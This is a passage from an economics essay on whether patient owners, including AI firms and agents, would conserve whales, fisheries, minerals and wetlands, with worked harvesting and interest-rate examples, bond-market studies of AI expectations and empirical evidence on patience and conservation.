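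Managers can shorten the horizon further. A manager who expects to leave in four years and whose bonus depends on yearly profit has little reason to let an agent plan forty years ahead. An investment fund that must repay its investors after ten years can't hold a forest for fifty years. It may still keep the trees standing if a buyer will pay for their later growth, but the buyer's willingness to do so depends on the return they require.

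*If all invested dollars are managed by agents*, a LessWrong post, describes a world where everyone with money has access to the same powerful AI and tells it to earn the highest possible return. The AI's own patience then doesn't affect who grows rich. Owners who reinvest their profits still build wealth faster than those who withdraw them, so competition could favour patient owners even if every agent applied the market interest rate.

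Agents may get more freedom as owners supervise them less. Hadfield and Koh (2025) expect that within a decade, AI agents across the economy may carry out complex plans over long periods with little direct human oversight. An agent's own patience would then affect more decisions. But as long as its owners can withdraw its capital or shut it down, even a perfectly patient agent has the same reason to harvest resources early as anyone who might lose their property.

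## When does a patient owner keep a living resource alive?

The case for conservation is strongest when one secure owner controls a whole living stock, such as a herd or a fishery, because nobody else can take what the owner leaves to grow. In 1962 the economists James Crutchfield and Arnold Zellner concluded that a sole owner, however impatient, would never push a fish stock below the level that gives the largest sustainable catch.

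The mathematician Colin Clark showed in *The Economics of Overexploitation* (1973) that a sole owner may earn most by killing every animal and investing the proceeds, if the stock grows more slowly than money does. The University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007) quotes his warning that a corporate owner "might actually prefer extermination to conservation". Clark's main example was the blue whale, which reproduces slowly.

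### Whales and the interest rate

Suppose a company owns 50,000 whales in a sea that could support 100,000. The population grows by up to 5 percent a year when whales are scarce, and more slowly as the sea fills up. At 50,000, it grows by 1,250 a year, so the company can catch that many every year for ever. If each whale brings a profit of $20,000, the catch earns $25 million a year.

Killing all 50,000 whales would bring in $1 billion, if the price held up. At 5 percent interest, that sum would earn $50 million a year, twice as much as the living whales. At 1 percent it would earn only $10 million, so the owner would make more by keeping the whales alive.

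The company can also kill some of the whales and keep the rest. At 3 percent interest, it earns the most by reducing the population to 20,000. Selling the other 30,000 brings in $600 million, which earns $18 million a year in interest, and the remaining whales provide a yearly catch of 800, worth $16 million. The total is $34 million a year, compared with $30 million from killing them all and $25 million from keeping all 50,000.

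### How much of the stock the owner keeps

The general rule follows from comparing one more living animal with the money it would fetch. Biologists often assume logistic growth, in which a stock of x animals grows each year by

g × x × (1 − x/K),

where K is the natural level, at which the stock stops growing, and g is the maximum growth rate. If the owner spares one more animal, yearly growth changes by g(1 − 2x/K) animals. If the owner sells it and invests the money, the yearly return is r, the discount rate. The owner should let the stock grow as long as the first figure is higher and stop when the two are equal. Setting g(1 − 2x/K) = r gives

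best stock = (K/2) × (1 − r/g).

This assumes that harvesting costs nothing and that the price stays the same however many animals the owner sells. Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger (2016), in *Harvesting the Commons*, derive the same long-run stock for a community that manages a resource jointly and can harvest it cheaply. For a stock that can grow by 5 percent a year, the rule gives these results:

| Discount rate | Share of the natural level the owner keeps | Yearly catch if the natural level is 100,000 |
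|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 1,250 |
| 1% | 40% | 1,200 |
| 3% | 20% | 800 |
| 5% or more | none | none |

Patience can therefore save a species. An owner who discounts at 5 percent exterminates the whales, while one who discounts at 1 percent keeps 40,000 of them. But even a perfectly patient owner reduces the population to half its natural level, because a population at its natural level has no surplus to catch.

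As with the woodland, an owner who can invest elsewhere has to use the market interest rate. That rate may stay high even if owners are patient, because new machines keep earning good returns. If the market pays 5 percent, a perfectly patient company that wants only wealth will kill every whale and invest the proceeds.

The result changes if the owner also values living whales, for their own sake or because tourists pay to see them. Let v be the yearly value of a living whale as a percentage of its sale price. The best stock is then (K/2) × (1 + (v − r)/g), up to the natural level. If a whale sells for $20,000 and is worth $1,000 a year to the owner alive, v is 5 percent. A perfectly patient owner would then kill no whales, and one who discounts at 5 percent would keep half the natural number.

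### Rebuilding a depleted stock

*Optimal harvesting under annuity and compound interest laws* describes a finding that, for a broad class of growth models, the best policy is to harvest the stock down to a fixed level and no further. Under this policy, an owner whose stock is already below that level takes nothing until it recovers. A whale population that has fallen to 10 percent of its natural level and can grow by up to 5 percent a year needs about 36 years without hunting to reach 40 percent. Norway accepted a similar wait when its spring-spawning herring collapsed around 1970, and banned fishing for about twenty years.

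The owner must also know how fast the stock grows. Suppose an owner with a discount rate of 1 percent believes that the whales can grow by 8 percent a year, when the true figure is 5 percent. The owner reduces them to about 44,000 and then takes 1,970 a year. The population can never replace more than 1,250 a year, so a patient owner who didn't recount the whales would wipe them out by mistake. Struben, in *Decision rules and assumptions in overexploitation of renewable resources*, cites experiments by Erling Moxnes in which people overexploited fish and reindeer even without competitors.

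### When rare animals cost more to catch

The rule above ignores the cost of hunting, which usually rises as animals become harder to find. Sparing an animal then has a second benefit, because it makes the others cheaper to catch. The condition for the best stock becomes

g(1 − 2x/K) + (yearly saving on the catch from one more animal ÷ profit per animal) = r.

Suppose a whale costs twice as much to catch when whales are half as common, and hunting loses money once fewer than 20 percent of the natural number remain. The owner then keeps 60 percent of the natural number at a discount rate of zero, 54 percent at 1 percent, 44 percent at 3 percent and 37 percent at 5 percent. Hunting below 20 percent is unprofitable at any discount rate.

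In *Economics of overexploitation revisited*, Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn (2007) estimated such costs for two kinds of Pacific tuna and for Australian tiger prawns and orange roughy, a slow-growing deep-sea fish. In all four fisheries, the most profitable stock was larger than the stock that gives the largest sustainable catch. According to the University of Washington, boats fishing the more profitable stock needed 20 to 30 percent less effort for the same or a slightly smaller catch.

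This is the best evidence that a profit-seeking owner would keep a large stock, but it covers only four fisheries. Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2010) replied in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources* that the fear of extinction under private ownership is "not baseless". The economists on the other side answered, in a comment with the same title, that nobody can presume extermination would be profitable. They showed that an owner may keep a large stock of a slow-growing fish even when the discount rate is far above the fish's growth rate.

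The dispute depends largely on how steeply the cost of catching fish rises as the stock shrinks. Herring swim in dense schools, so boats can catch the last of them almost as cheaply as the first. Clark showed that, in his opponents' model, extermination never pays if doubling both the fishing effort and the stock more than doubles the catch. Otherwise, some combination of prices, costs and discount rates makes it pay. His opponents estimated that doubling both would exactly double the catch in one of the four fisheries, so extermination could pay there.

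Clark's original article also allowed for rising costs. Struben quotes its condition that extermination pays whenever the discount rate is more than twice the maximum growth rate and the last animal still sells for more than it costs to catch. The threshold is twice as high as in the rule without costs because sparing an animal also makes other catches cheaper, which can at most double the return from sparing it.

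### When patience comes too late

Some species die out once their numbers fall below a minimum, for example because the survivors can't find mates. Berck (1979), in *Open Access and Extinction*, argues that the danger depends on how this minimum compares with the smallest population still worth hunting. The cost of hunting protects a species that needs 1,000 animals if hunters stop making money at 2,000, but not if they can still profit at 500.

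*A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) shows that even an owner with a low discount rate may exterminate a species whose population is barely above the minimum it needs to survive. Suppose the species needs 1,000 animals and 1,001 remain. If the surplus above 1,000 grows by 5 percent a year, it takes about 140 years to grow from one animal to a thousand. For any discount rate above zero, there is a population so close to the minimum that the owner gains more by killing the remaining animals than by waiting. AI firms that become patient only after a period of reckless growth may therefore inherit stocks that are no longer worth rebuilding.

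A large stock can instead protect the resource. In *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1979) assumed that the benefit from each extra animal depends on how many the owner harvests at once, as it does when a big catch lowers the price. They found that even when the discount rate exceeds the maximum growth rate, extermination is optimal only if the stock is small to begin with.

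Random changes in the environment make extermination more attractive, because a run of bad years can kill animals that the owner has spared. *Optimal sustainable harvesting of populations in random environments* (2018) quotes an influential earlier finding that immediate extermination will often be the most profitable policy even when the discount rate is below the level that would make it so in models without chance.

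### Minerals

Minerals do not grow, so an owner who leaves them in the ground gains only if their price rises. Under economist Harold Hotelling's 1931 rule, the price minus the cost of extraction rises each year at the market interest rate. Suppose ore is worth 100 today after extraction costs, and interest is 5 percent. Owners who expect less than 105 next year sell now, which lowers today's price and leaves less ore for next year. Owners who expect more than 105 wait, which raises today's price and leaves more ore for next year. The price therefore settles where selling and waiting are equally profitable.

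*Optimal Consumption of Resources* analyses the simplest case, a fixed quantity of a resource that costs nothing to extract or store. If buyers also spend the same total each year whatever the price, competing owners facing 5 percent interest extract about 4.8 percent of what remains each year, and less than 1 percent of the original deposit is left after a century. At 1 percent interest, they extract about 1 percent of the remainder each year, and 37 percent is left after a century.

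A lower interest rate therefore slows mining, but the owners still intend to sell everything. Slower coal mining delays the damage to the climate, and prevents some of it only if a cheaper energy source replaces coal before the owners have sold it all.

### When anyone can harvest

Under open access, nobody can stop others from harvesting. Suppose a thousand equally efficient AI firms hunt the same whales. A firm that spares a whale gives up $20,000 now for about a one in a thousand chance of catching it later. This is like owning the whale with a hazard rate of 99.9 percent, so even a firm with no pure time preference has almost no reason to wait.

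Dasgupta and colleagues prove a stronger result for a population of users so large that no individual noticeably affects the stock. Each user harvests until taking a little more isn't worth the cost. The discount rate doesn't affect this decision, so patient users take exactly as much as impatient ones.

Whether the resource survives depends on how much its users want to take in total. The whale population in the earlier example can replace at most 1,250 whales a year. If hunting is so expensive that hunters want to take no more than that, a population that starts at its natural level survives without an owner. In one of Dasgupta and colleagues' examples, halving the cost of harvesting quadruples what each user takes. If cheaper ships likewise raised the yearly catch from 1,250 to 5,000, hunters would kill the last of 100,000 whales after about 24 years, whether they discounted the future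 at 1 percent or 4 percent.

In this example, the cost of catching a whale doesn't depend on how many are left. If the cost rises as whales become scarce, users with open access stop when hunting is no longer profitable, which was at 20 percent of the natural number in the earlier example. A sole owner who cared only about the current season would stop at the same point, so open access can lead even perfectly patient users to deplete a stock as far as such an owner would.

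### Watching and punishing one another

Patience becomes useful again if a few users deal with one another repeatedly. Suppose two AI firms share a lake, and each earns $10 million a year while both limit their catch. If one secretly overfishes, it earns $30 million a year until the other notices. After that, both overfish and earn $2 million a year each. If the other firm notices after one year, limiting the catch is more profitable than cheating at any discount rate up to 40 percent. If it takes ten years to notice, limiting the catch is more profitable only at rates up to about 3.4 percent. If it never notices, cheating is more profitable at every discount rate.

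Patient firms can therefore cooperate with less supervision than impatient ones, but they still need some. In Alanya, each fisher had a numbered spot for the day, so a cheat was easy to notice. Supervision is harder to organise when there are many users. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that if checking on others takes even a little time or money, no single user has a reason to do it, though all of them may gain by sharing the burden.

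Copeland and Taylor (2009), in *Trade, Tragedy, and the Commons*, consider a government that limits harvests but can't see everything users do. Its harshest penalty for cheating is to take away the right to harvest. Suppose this right earns 10 a year for someone who obeys the rules and 100 for someone who doesn't. At a discount rate of 5 percent, lawful harvesting is worth 200, so a 45 percent yearly chance of losing the right is enough to deter cheating. At 1 percent, it is worth 1,000, and a 9 percent chance is enough.

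Users in Copeland and Taylor's model discount the future both because they are impatient and because they may die. An AI firm with no natural lifespan would therefore be easier to deter than a person, unless it expected its owners to shut it down. Copeland and Taylor conclude that a country never escapes open access if it has many short-lived users, a slow-growing resource and weak punishments. Countries with stronger enforcement can protect the resource at least partly when its price is high, because users then have more to lose.

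### What nobody owns

Stavins (2011) distinguishes open access from common property, which a group owns and can close to outsiders. He includes air quality, the ozone layer and climate stability among open-access problems. Dasgupta and colleagues add the high seas. Coastal states can limit fishing within 200 nautical miles of their shores, but no state owns the fish beyond that. A forest may have an owner, but the owner can't charge everyone who benefits from the carbon it stores.

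Therefore, no owner can apply the rule for the best stock to the atmosphere, the climate or the open ocean. Patient AI firms would have to agree on limits, or governments would have to impose them.

Governments have managed this for the ozone layer. In 1987 they agreed to limit the chemicals that destroy it, and members of the treaty had to stop trading those chemicals with countries that stayed outside. The Paris Agreement on climate change, by contrast, has no penalty for a country that misses its emissions target.

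## Can patient investment destroy more nature?

A patient owner keeps more whales than an impatient one if nothing else in the economy changes. But patient owners also save more, and their savings pay for machines, mines and power plants that take up land. The market interest rate can also be high in a fast-growing economy, even when every owner is perfectly patient.

### Conversion as an investment

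In Becker's model, patient saving lowers the return on capital, which can protect a slow-growing woodland. But the return falls because savers add machines, which require land, ore and power. If capital earns a third of output and machines lose 5 percent of their value a year, lowering the return from 5 to 1 percent takes about 2.15 times as many machines.

Killing whales brings in money at once but reduces later catches, so a low discount rate favours sparing them. Many other ways of exploiting nature cost money first and bring it in later. Suppose the timber from a swamp forest just covers the cost of felling it. Draining the land and planting oil palms costs another 1,000, and the palms then earn 50 a year more than the forest did, indefinitely. An owner who discounts at 3 percent values that extra income at 1,667 and converts the forest. An owner who discounts at 7 percent values it at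 714 and leaves the forest standing.

In *Notes on Biodiversity Conservation, The Rate of Interest and Discounting*, Tisdell (2009) concludes that a higher interest rate is more likely than not to help biodiversity, because he thinks most conversion is like the palm plantation. He doesn't count real cases. He expects a higher rate to help under open access too, because it makes boats and equipment more expensive to finance, even though hunters' own patience makes no difference there.

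Mining needs capital too. Farzin (1984) showed in *The Effect of the Discount Rate on Depletion of Exhaustible Resources* that a lower discount rate doesn't always slow the depletion of a mineral. A lower rate makes ore in the ground more valuable, which encourages owners to wait, but it also reduces the capital cost of digging the ore up, as Stollery (1990) explains in *The discount rate and resource extraction*. Farzin adds that producing a substitute also takes capital. If a lower rate makes the substitute cheaper, mine owners can't charge as much for ore, and buyers use it up faster.

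Whether a lower interest rate speeds up depletion depends on the size of the deposit. Farzin proved that there are always at least two ranges of size in which it does, and a simple example shows why. Suppose a tonne of ore costs $10 to extract, plus the interest on $200 of equipment. A tonne of the substitute costs $50, plus the interest on $1,000 of equipment. Buyers spend $100 million a year whatever the price. The price of ore follows Hotelling's rule and reaches the cost of the substitute just as the deposit runs out.

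| Size of deposit | Years until it runs out at 5% interest | At 1% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| 300 million tonnes | 91 | 115 |
| 3 billion tonnes | 632 | 519 |

When the interest rate falls from 5 to 1 percent, the cost of the substitute falls from $100 to $60 and the cost of extraction falls from $20 to $12. If the deposit is small, the price of ore stays close to the cost of the substitute, so it falls and buyers take more each year. If the deposit is huge, the price stays close to the cost of extraction for centuries, so buyers also take more. If the deposit is medium-sized, the owners' greater willingness to wait outweighs the effect of cheaper equipment, and extraction slows.

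Patience may also lead a logging company to cut untouched forest sooner. *A Note on High Discount Rates and Depletion of Primary Forests* (Bulte and van Soest, 1996) models a company that has a fixed period, fifty years in the simulations, to clear a tropical forest. Untouched forest has stopped growing, but once the company has taken the largest trees, the smaller ones get more light and grow, and it can fell them later. Logging the old forest is therefore partly an investment in the new one, and that investment is worth more to a patient company. In the simulations, raising the discount rate from a low level, which makes the company less patient, delays the logging of untouched forest, while raising the rate further speeds up the logging. The company has to clear everything by the deadline whatever its discount rate, so the model can't show whether patience would save a forest permanently.

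Across the whole economy, the effect of a low interest rate on nature depends on why the rate is low. If people save more, the rate falls and investment rises. If profitable projects become scarce, the rate and investment both fall. Tisdell regards the accumulation of machines, buildings and other human-made capital as the main cause of biodiversity loss, so he expects a lower rate to harm nature in the first case and benefit it in the second. Patient AI firms would lower the rate in the first way, by saving.

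TEEB's *Discounting ethics and options for maintaining biodiversity and ecosystem integrity*, a chapter from an international study of the economics of nature, repeats this argument. The argument's premise fits the period since the Industrial Revolution well, but it need not always hold. For example, a solar farm may replace a coal mine, and machines that raise crop yields may free farmland for forest.

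### When people value nature directly

So far, nature has mattered only for the income it brings. Rowthorn and Brown (1999), in *When a High Discount Rate Encourages Biodiversity*, assume that people also value species. They model land that can either produce goods or shelter species, and calculate the best amount to preserve permanently.

A patient society builds up more capital, which makes another hectare of farmland more productive. But people with plenty of goods will also give up more of them to keep a species. The larger effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily extra goods make up for lost species. Suppose extra capital doubles both people's consumption and the output of another hectare of farmland. In the standard formula, the amount of goods people would give up for another species rises by a factor of 2^(1/e), where e is the elasticity. If e is 2,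 the factor is about 1.4, which is less than the doubling in farmland output, so society converts more land. If e is 0.5, the factor is 4, so society preserves more.

Rowthorn and Brown find that a low discount rate leads to less land being preserved whenever the elasticity is above 1. This can also happen when the elasticity is below 1, if cheaper capital adds more to the demand for land by expanding production than it removes by letting machines replace land.

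Patience favours preservation more clearly when people value an untouched place and exploiting it pays only once. Suppose a valley contains ore worth 500, and people would pay 10 a year for ever to keep the valley intact. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the intact valley is worth 200, so they mine it. At 1 percent, it is worth 1,000, so they preserve it.

Krautkraemer (1985), in *Optimal Growth, Resource Amenities and the Preservation of Natural Environments*, studied a growing economy that faces this kind of choice. He found that permanent preservation requires stricter conditions than earlier economists had thought. Rising consumption and falling commodity prices are not enough, and the economy's starting capital can matter a great deal. For example, an economy with few machines may need the ore to build more, and may open the mine before its people are rich enough to want the valley intact.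 Krautkraemer (1988), in *The rate of discount and the preservation of natural environments*, and Barrett (1992), in *Economic growth and environmental preservation*, studied the same conflict between growth and preservation.

In all these cases, the people who value nature also decide what happens to it, which may not be true in an economy run by AI firms.

### Why growth raises the interest rate

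Becker's model describes an economy that has stopped growing. In a growing economy, the interest rate is usually higher than the most patient household's discount rate. Economists describe the relationship with the Ramsey rule:

market interest rate = ρ + σ × growth rate.

Here ρ is pure time preference, and σ is the elasticity of marginal utility from the Treasury's formula. People who expect to be much richer next year have little reason to save today, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest rates.

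Suppose everyone is perfectly patient (ρ = 0) and σ = 1. A wetland yields 100 a year forever, and a buyer offers 1,000 for the site.

| Growth rate | Market interest rate | Value of the wetland | Yearly income from investing the 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 5,000 | 20 |
| 10% | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 30% | 30% | 333 | 300 |

The owner refuses the offer when the economy grows by 2 percent a year but accepts it when the economy grows by 30 percent a year, even though the owner is equally patient in both cases.

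An AI agent with a σ of zero would save even without a high interest rate. But if new machines still returned 30 percent, it could earn 300 a year by selling the wetland and buying machines, so it would sell too.

A high interest rate discourages conversions of nature that pay off slowly, such as the palm plantation. But in a boom the rate is high because new projects pay well, and on Tisdell's analysis investment then rises with it. Investment can therefore destroy more nature both when patient saving lowers the rate and when growth raises it.

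### What bond markets reveal about AI

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in *AGI and the EMH*, argue that AI powerful enough to transform the economy would raise interest rates in this way. They calculate that, with a time preference of 1 percent and a σ of 1, a rise in growth from 2 to 30 percent would raise the real interest rate from 3 to 31 percent. A serious risk of human extinction would raise it too, because people who expect to die soon have little reason to save, and those people would also have little reason to keep a wetland.

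Chow and colleagues use the argument to work out what investors expect. At the end of 2022, 30-year American government bonds paid 1.6 percent a year above inflation. In their model, the rate would be 2.8 percent if nobody expected transformative AI. It would be 5.9 percent if investors expected a 2 to 4 percent chance of such AI arriving each year, a forecast based on the work of the researcher Ajeya Cotra. A 50 percent chance of arrival within five years would add 13 percentage points. They conclude that either such AI was further off than many people thought, or investors were badly wrong.

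To support the theory, they show that higher real interest rates in four countries tended to come before faster growth. They ran no formal statistical tests and warn that the periods they compare overlap. They also consider the objection that people who don't expect to gain from AI would keep saving, and reply that the rich influence interest rates most because they own the most.

Later tests by Andrews and Farboodi found, surprisingly, that American bond yields fell around the release of major AI models. In *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), they inferred that investors had lowered their expectations of growth, their fear of extinction, or both. In *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?* (2025), they put the typical fall in long-term yields at more than a tenth of a percentage point. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026) covers 30 releases between November 2022 and December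 2025. The falls lasted for weeks, and most came around releases that crowdsourced forecasters treated as good news about AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi take this as a sign that investors may think AI could transform the economy.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reproduced the falls in yields, but found that yields rose by roughly ten basis points around the typical release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Across both kinds of release, the total effect is hard to distinguish from zero.

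A fall in yields is also hard to interpret. People who fear that AI will take their wages may save more, which lowers yields even if they expect a boom. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* likewise questions whether lower yields show that investors expect less growth.

These tests make it harder to read investors' views of AI from bond yields. They don't show how high interest rates would go if the economy actually grew by 30 percent a year. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) includes a model in which the rate settles at about 35 percent once growth reaches 30 percent. This figure follows from the assumed growth rate, so it illustrates the theory but doesn't test it.

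### Could scarcity save the wetland?

The wetland in the example yields 100 a year for ever, but its benefits might become more valuable as the economy grows. TEEB quotes the economists Thomas Sterner and Martin Persson, who argue that if factories make more and more phones while clean water and wild species decline, the price of nature should rise relative to the price of phones.

If the wetland's yearly benefit grows at a rate h, the wetland is worth 100/(r − h), where r is the interest rate. At 30 percent interest, the owner refuses 1,000 only if h is above 20 percent. How fast the benefit grows depends on how easily goods can replace it. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, the yearly benefit of an unchanged wetland grows about half as fast as consumption, or 15 percent a year, so the wetland is worth 667 and the owner still sells. With an elasticity of 1, the benefit grows as fast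 as the economy, which cancels the growth part of the interest rate, so a perfectly patient owner would refuse any price.

TEEB also describes a formula by the economists Anthony Fisher and John Krutilla that builds this into a project's appraisal. The formula lets the benefits of development shrink over time and the benefits of preservation grow. Suppose a dam costs 200 to build and brings in 100 a year, but destroys a river worth 40 a year. At 5 percent interest, the dam's net value is 2,000 − 800 − 200 = 1,000. If the dam's benefits shrink by 2 percent a year and the river's grow by 2 percent, the net value falls to about −105. TEEB warns that there is no fixed rule for the size of these adjustments.

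The price of nature rises only if the people or firms that want it have more and more to spend. If AI firms receive nearly all the new income and have no use for marsh birds, while birdwatchers' incomes stay flat, their offers won't grow by 20 percent a year.

A shortage of nature could also slow economic growth. *Discounting in the Presence of Scarce Ecosystem Services* shows that when production depends on natural services that are hard to replace and grow slowly, consumption growth slows over time and the discount rate falls towards a low value. This would make the remaining wetlands worth more, though perhaps only after firms had used up enough nature for the shortage to affect them.

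### Uncertain interest rates

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 1998 that uncertainty about future interest rates justifies using a lower rate for the distant future. *Discounting the Distant Future* (Farmer, Geanakoplos and colleagues, 2014) examines the idea. Suppose the rate will be either 2 percent or 30 percent for ever, with equal chances. At 2 percent, 100 due in a century is worth 13.8 today, and at 30 percent it is worth practically nothing. The average of these values is 6.9, which corresponds to a constant rate of 2.7 percent, well below the 16 percent average of the two rates.

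The wetland is worth 5,000 at the lower rate and 333 at the higher one, or 2,667 on average, so an owner who had to decide today would refuse an offer of 1,000. But if the rate turned out to be 30 percent and the offer still stood, the owner would then sell, so uncertainty would only have delayed the sale.

The delay has some value of its own, because destroying a wetland is irreversible. *A General Equilibrium Model of Environmental Option Values* (Shibayama and Fraser, 2011) finds that irreversibility gives the environment a significant option value, the value of keeping a choice open.

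In 2009, Farmer and Geanakoplos analysed interest rates that change by random percentages and have no tendency to return to normal. With such rates, the weight of a benefit in the very long run is inversely proportional to the square root of the delay. A benefit due in 400 years has about half the weight of one due in 100 years, whereas at a constant 2 percent it would have about one 380th. Under the random rates, even a small benefit is infinitely valuable if it lasts for ever.

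The effect is much weaker if rates tend to return to an average, and there is evidence that they do. Farmer and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to between 87 and 318 years of records from 14 countries. For the United States, the average rate was 2.6 percent and the long-run rate, which applies to the distant future, was 2.1 percent. The long-run rate was positive in nine countries, where it was about a quarter lower than the average, and negative in the other five, partly because the records include periods of runaway inflation. None of these countries has sustained growth of 30 percent a year for decades, so the estimates are a poor guide to an AI boom.

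Governments can use lower discount rates for the distant future when they appraise public projects. In *Biodiversity valuation and the discount rate problem*, Freeman and Groom (2013) applied ten schedules of discount rates to two forestry cases and concluded that standard methods are likely to reject biodiversity protection projects that would benefit society. But a firm deciding whether to sell a forest would still use the market interest rate.

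### When growth ends

An economy that grows by 30 percent a year becomes about 2,600 times as large in thirty years, so such growth is unlikely to last long. The Ramsey rule implies that when it ends, the interest rate will fall back to the rate of pure time preference. Patient owners would then place a high value on any remaining wetlands.

An owner who foresees this may keep the wetland, but only if the boom is short. Suppose the interest rate is 30 percent during the boom and 2 percent afterwards. If the boom will last five years, the wetland is worth about 1,590 today, and the owner refuses the 1,000. If it will last ten years, the wetland is worth about 670, and the owner sells. Keeping and selling are equally profitable if the boom lasts a little over seven years.

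After the sale, the buyer may build on the site and species found only there may die out, so the owner can't restore the wetland when rates fall. Tisdell raises a similar concern about John Maynard Keynes's prediction that capital might one day become so plentiful that its return would fall to zero. Tisdell suggests that by then the economy would have converted a great deal of nature into machines and buildings.

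We can infer from these models that AI firms would do most of their damage before interest rates fell, but none of the models tests this. The inference depends on a long boom and on owners who are free to sell. If the law protected the wetland until growth slowed, patient owners might then want to keep it.

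## Do patient people, firms and AI models treat the environment better?

In theory, a patient owner may protect nature or may pay to convert it to other uses. To find out which happens in practice, researchers have compared patient and impatient people, and companies with longer and shorter time horizons. They have also observed AI models sharing a simulated fishery, where the group must limit its catch now to have fish to catch later.

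### Fishers who spare young animals

Fehr and Leibbrandt (2011), in *A field study on cooperativeness and impatience*, studied Brazilian fishers who earn most or all of their income from fishing grounds open to anyone. The fishers choose the mesh size of their nets and the hole size of their shrimp traps. Small openings bring in more today, but they catch young animals that would otherwise grow and breed. Fehr and Leibbrandt compared the size of these openings with each fisher's choices in two experiments, one that measured patience and a public goods game in which each player could keep a sum or put it into a pot that benefited the whole group.

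Patient fishers exploited the grounds less in their daily work, and so did those who gave more to the group in the game. Patience did not predict giving. Fehr and Leibbrandt had expected this result because the game had no later consequences. They therefore treat patience and cooperativeness as distinct traits, each separately linked to conservation. So patience was probably not just a sign of consideration for other fishers.

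The result is a little surprising, because Dasgupta and colleagues proved that patience makes no difference under open access when there are very many users. These fishers may be few enough, or return to the same waters often enough, to later catch some of the fish they spare, which would make this conservation for use.

Poverty could still explain part of the link. A fisher who has to feed his family tonight may take the early reward in an experiment and fish with a fine mesh, however much he cares about next year. The study also measured only the fishers' gear, so it doesn't show whether the patient fishers' restraint left more fish in the water or just left more for their neighbours to catch.

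### Who pays for the climate?

A gift to fight climate change mostly benefits other people, many of them not yet born. Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024), in *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*, asked about 8,000 American adults to divide $450 between themselves and a charity that fights climate change. Patient people gave more, and patience was linked to giving about as strongly as people's beliefs about what others do and approve of.

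This is the best evidence that patience goes with caring for the environment as well as with conserving resources for later use. But patience alone can't explain the gifts, since a perfectly patient person who cared about nobody else would have kept the money. Patience more likely strengthens the effect of concern people already have. The study experimentally varied people's beliefs about others, not their patience, so its result on patience is only a correlation.

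Patient people are also more willing to make green choices that save them money. In *Individual Time Preferences and Energy Efficiency*, Newell and Siikamäki (2015) found that American homeowners with lower discount rates were willing to pay more for an efficient water heater. They also found that discount rates varied with education, which may also affect how well people understand an energy label.

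Comparisons between countries are less encouraging. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries and found that people in richer countries tend to be more patient. Americans were among the most patient, yet the United States emits about three times as much carbon dioxide per person as the world average. Swedes were even more patient, and Sweden emits less per person within its borders than the world average, largely because most of its electricity comes from hydropower, nuclear plants and wind. Income and energy supply probably affect a country's emissions much more than its people's patience does.

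### Companies that reward long-term results

A company that plans far ahead may pollute less only because it is rich enough to afford both long-term planning and cleaner operations. To avoid this problem, Flammer and Bansal (2017), in *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, studied close shareholder votes. They collected 808 proposals from 1997 to 2012 that asked American companies to reward executives for long-term results, for instance with shares they couldn't sell soon. A company where such a proposal won 50.1 percent of the vote should resemble one where it won 49.9 percent, so the vote probably caused any later differences between them.

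| Estimated effect of narrowly passing the proposal | Year of the vote | One year later | Two to four years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on assets (percentage points) | −0.3 | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| Sales growth (percentage points) | −1.5 | +1.5 | +3.9 |
| Research spending as a share of assets (percentage points) | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Environmental strengths (number) | +0.10 | +0.16 | +0.17 |

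The effect in the last row is about one extra environmental strength for every six companies. With a standard error of 0.077, the true effect could plausibly lie between about 0.02 and 0.32. Only 65 of the votes came within five percentage points of the threshold. Flammer and Bansal also warn against extending their results to companies without activist shareholders.

A more serious weakness is that the environmental measure comes from a rating firm and counts good practices, so it can rise while pollution rises too. If sales really grew 3.9 percentage points faster for three years, output would end up about 12 percent higher, and a company that polluted as much per sale as before would pollute about 12 percent more in total. The executives' horizon was also only a few years, which is long for a bonus but much shorter than the decades a forest takes to grow.

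Flammer and Bansal expect greener conduct to benefit companies by improving their reputation and making employees and customers more satisfied. A company that follows this reasoning will protect whatever its customers and employees notice, but it has less reason to protect a remote wetland they have never heard of.

Owners can also pay for environmental results directly. Flammer, Hong and Minor studied companies that tied executives' pay to social and environmental criteria. By 2013, 37 percent of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index did so. Environmental ratings rose after companies adopted such criteria, and so did a measure of long-term orientation that compares how often a company's annual filings use words such as "long-term" and "short-term". The criteria themselves seem the most likely cause of the better ratings, so an impatient manager might have responded the same way.

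Pay can also do harm when it rewards only profit. In *Production and externalities*, Chen and Wittry (2026) argue that owners who find it costly to monitor managers rely more on performance pay, which can encourage production that harms society. They give the example of drug companies that market opioids aggressively and create social costs far above their legal liabilities. Lengthening a manager's horizon wouldn't help if other people still bore the harm in later years.

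### Private owners and long-term investors

Listed companies report profits every quarter, and many observers think this makes them short-sighted. In *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, Shive and Forster (2019) compared listed and private companies using American greenhouse gas data from 2007 to 2016. Independent private firms were less likely than listed firms to pollute and to incur penalties from the Environmental Protection Agency, but private firms backed by investment funds did no better than listed ones. These comparisons control for industry, location, time and many features of the firms.

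Different time horizons would explain this pattern, because investment funds usually sell a company within several years, while a family may keep it for generations. But a family may also live near its factory and breathe the same air, or care more about its local reputation. Shive and Forster didn't measure patience, and nothing close to chance, such as a narrow vote, decided which firms were private. Among listed companies, they found lower emissions where mutual funds owned more of the shares and where boards were larger, and they suggest closer oversight may be the reason.

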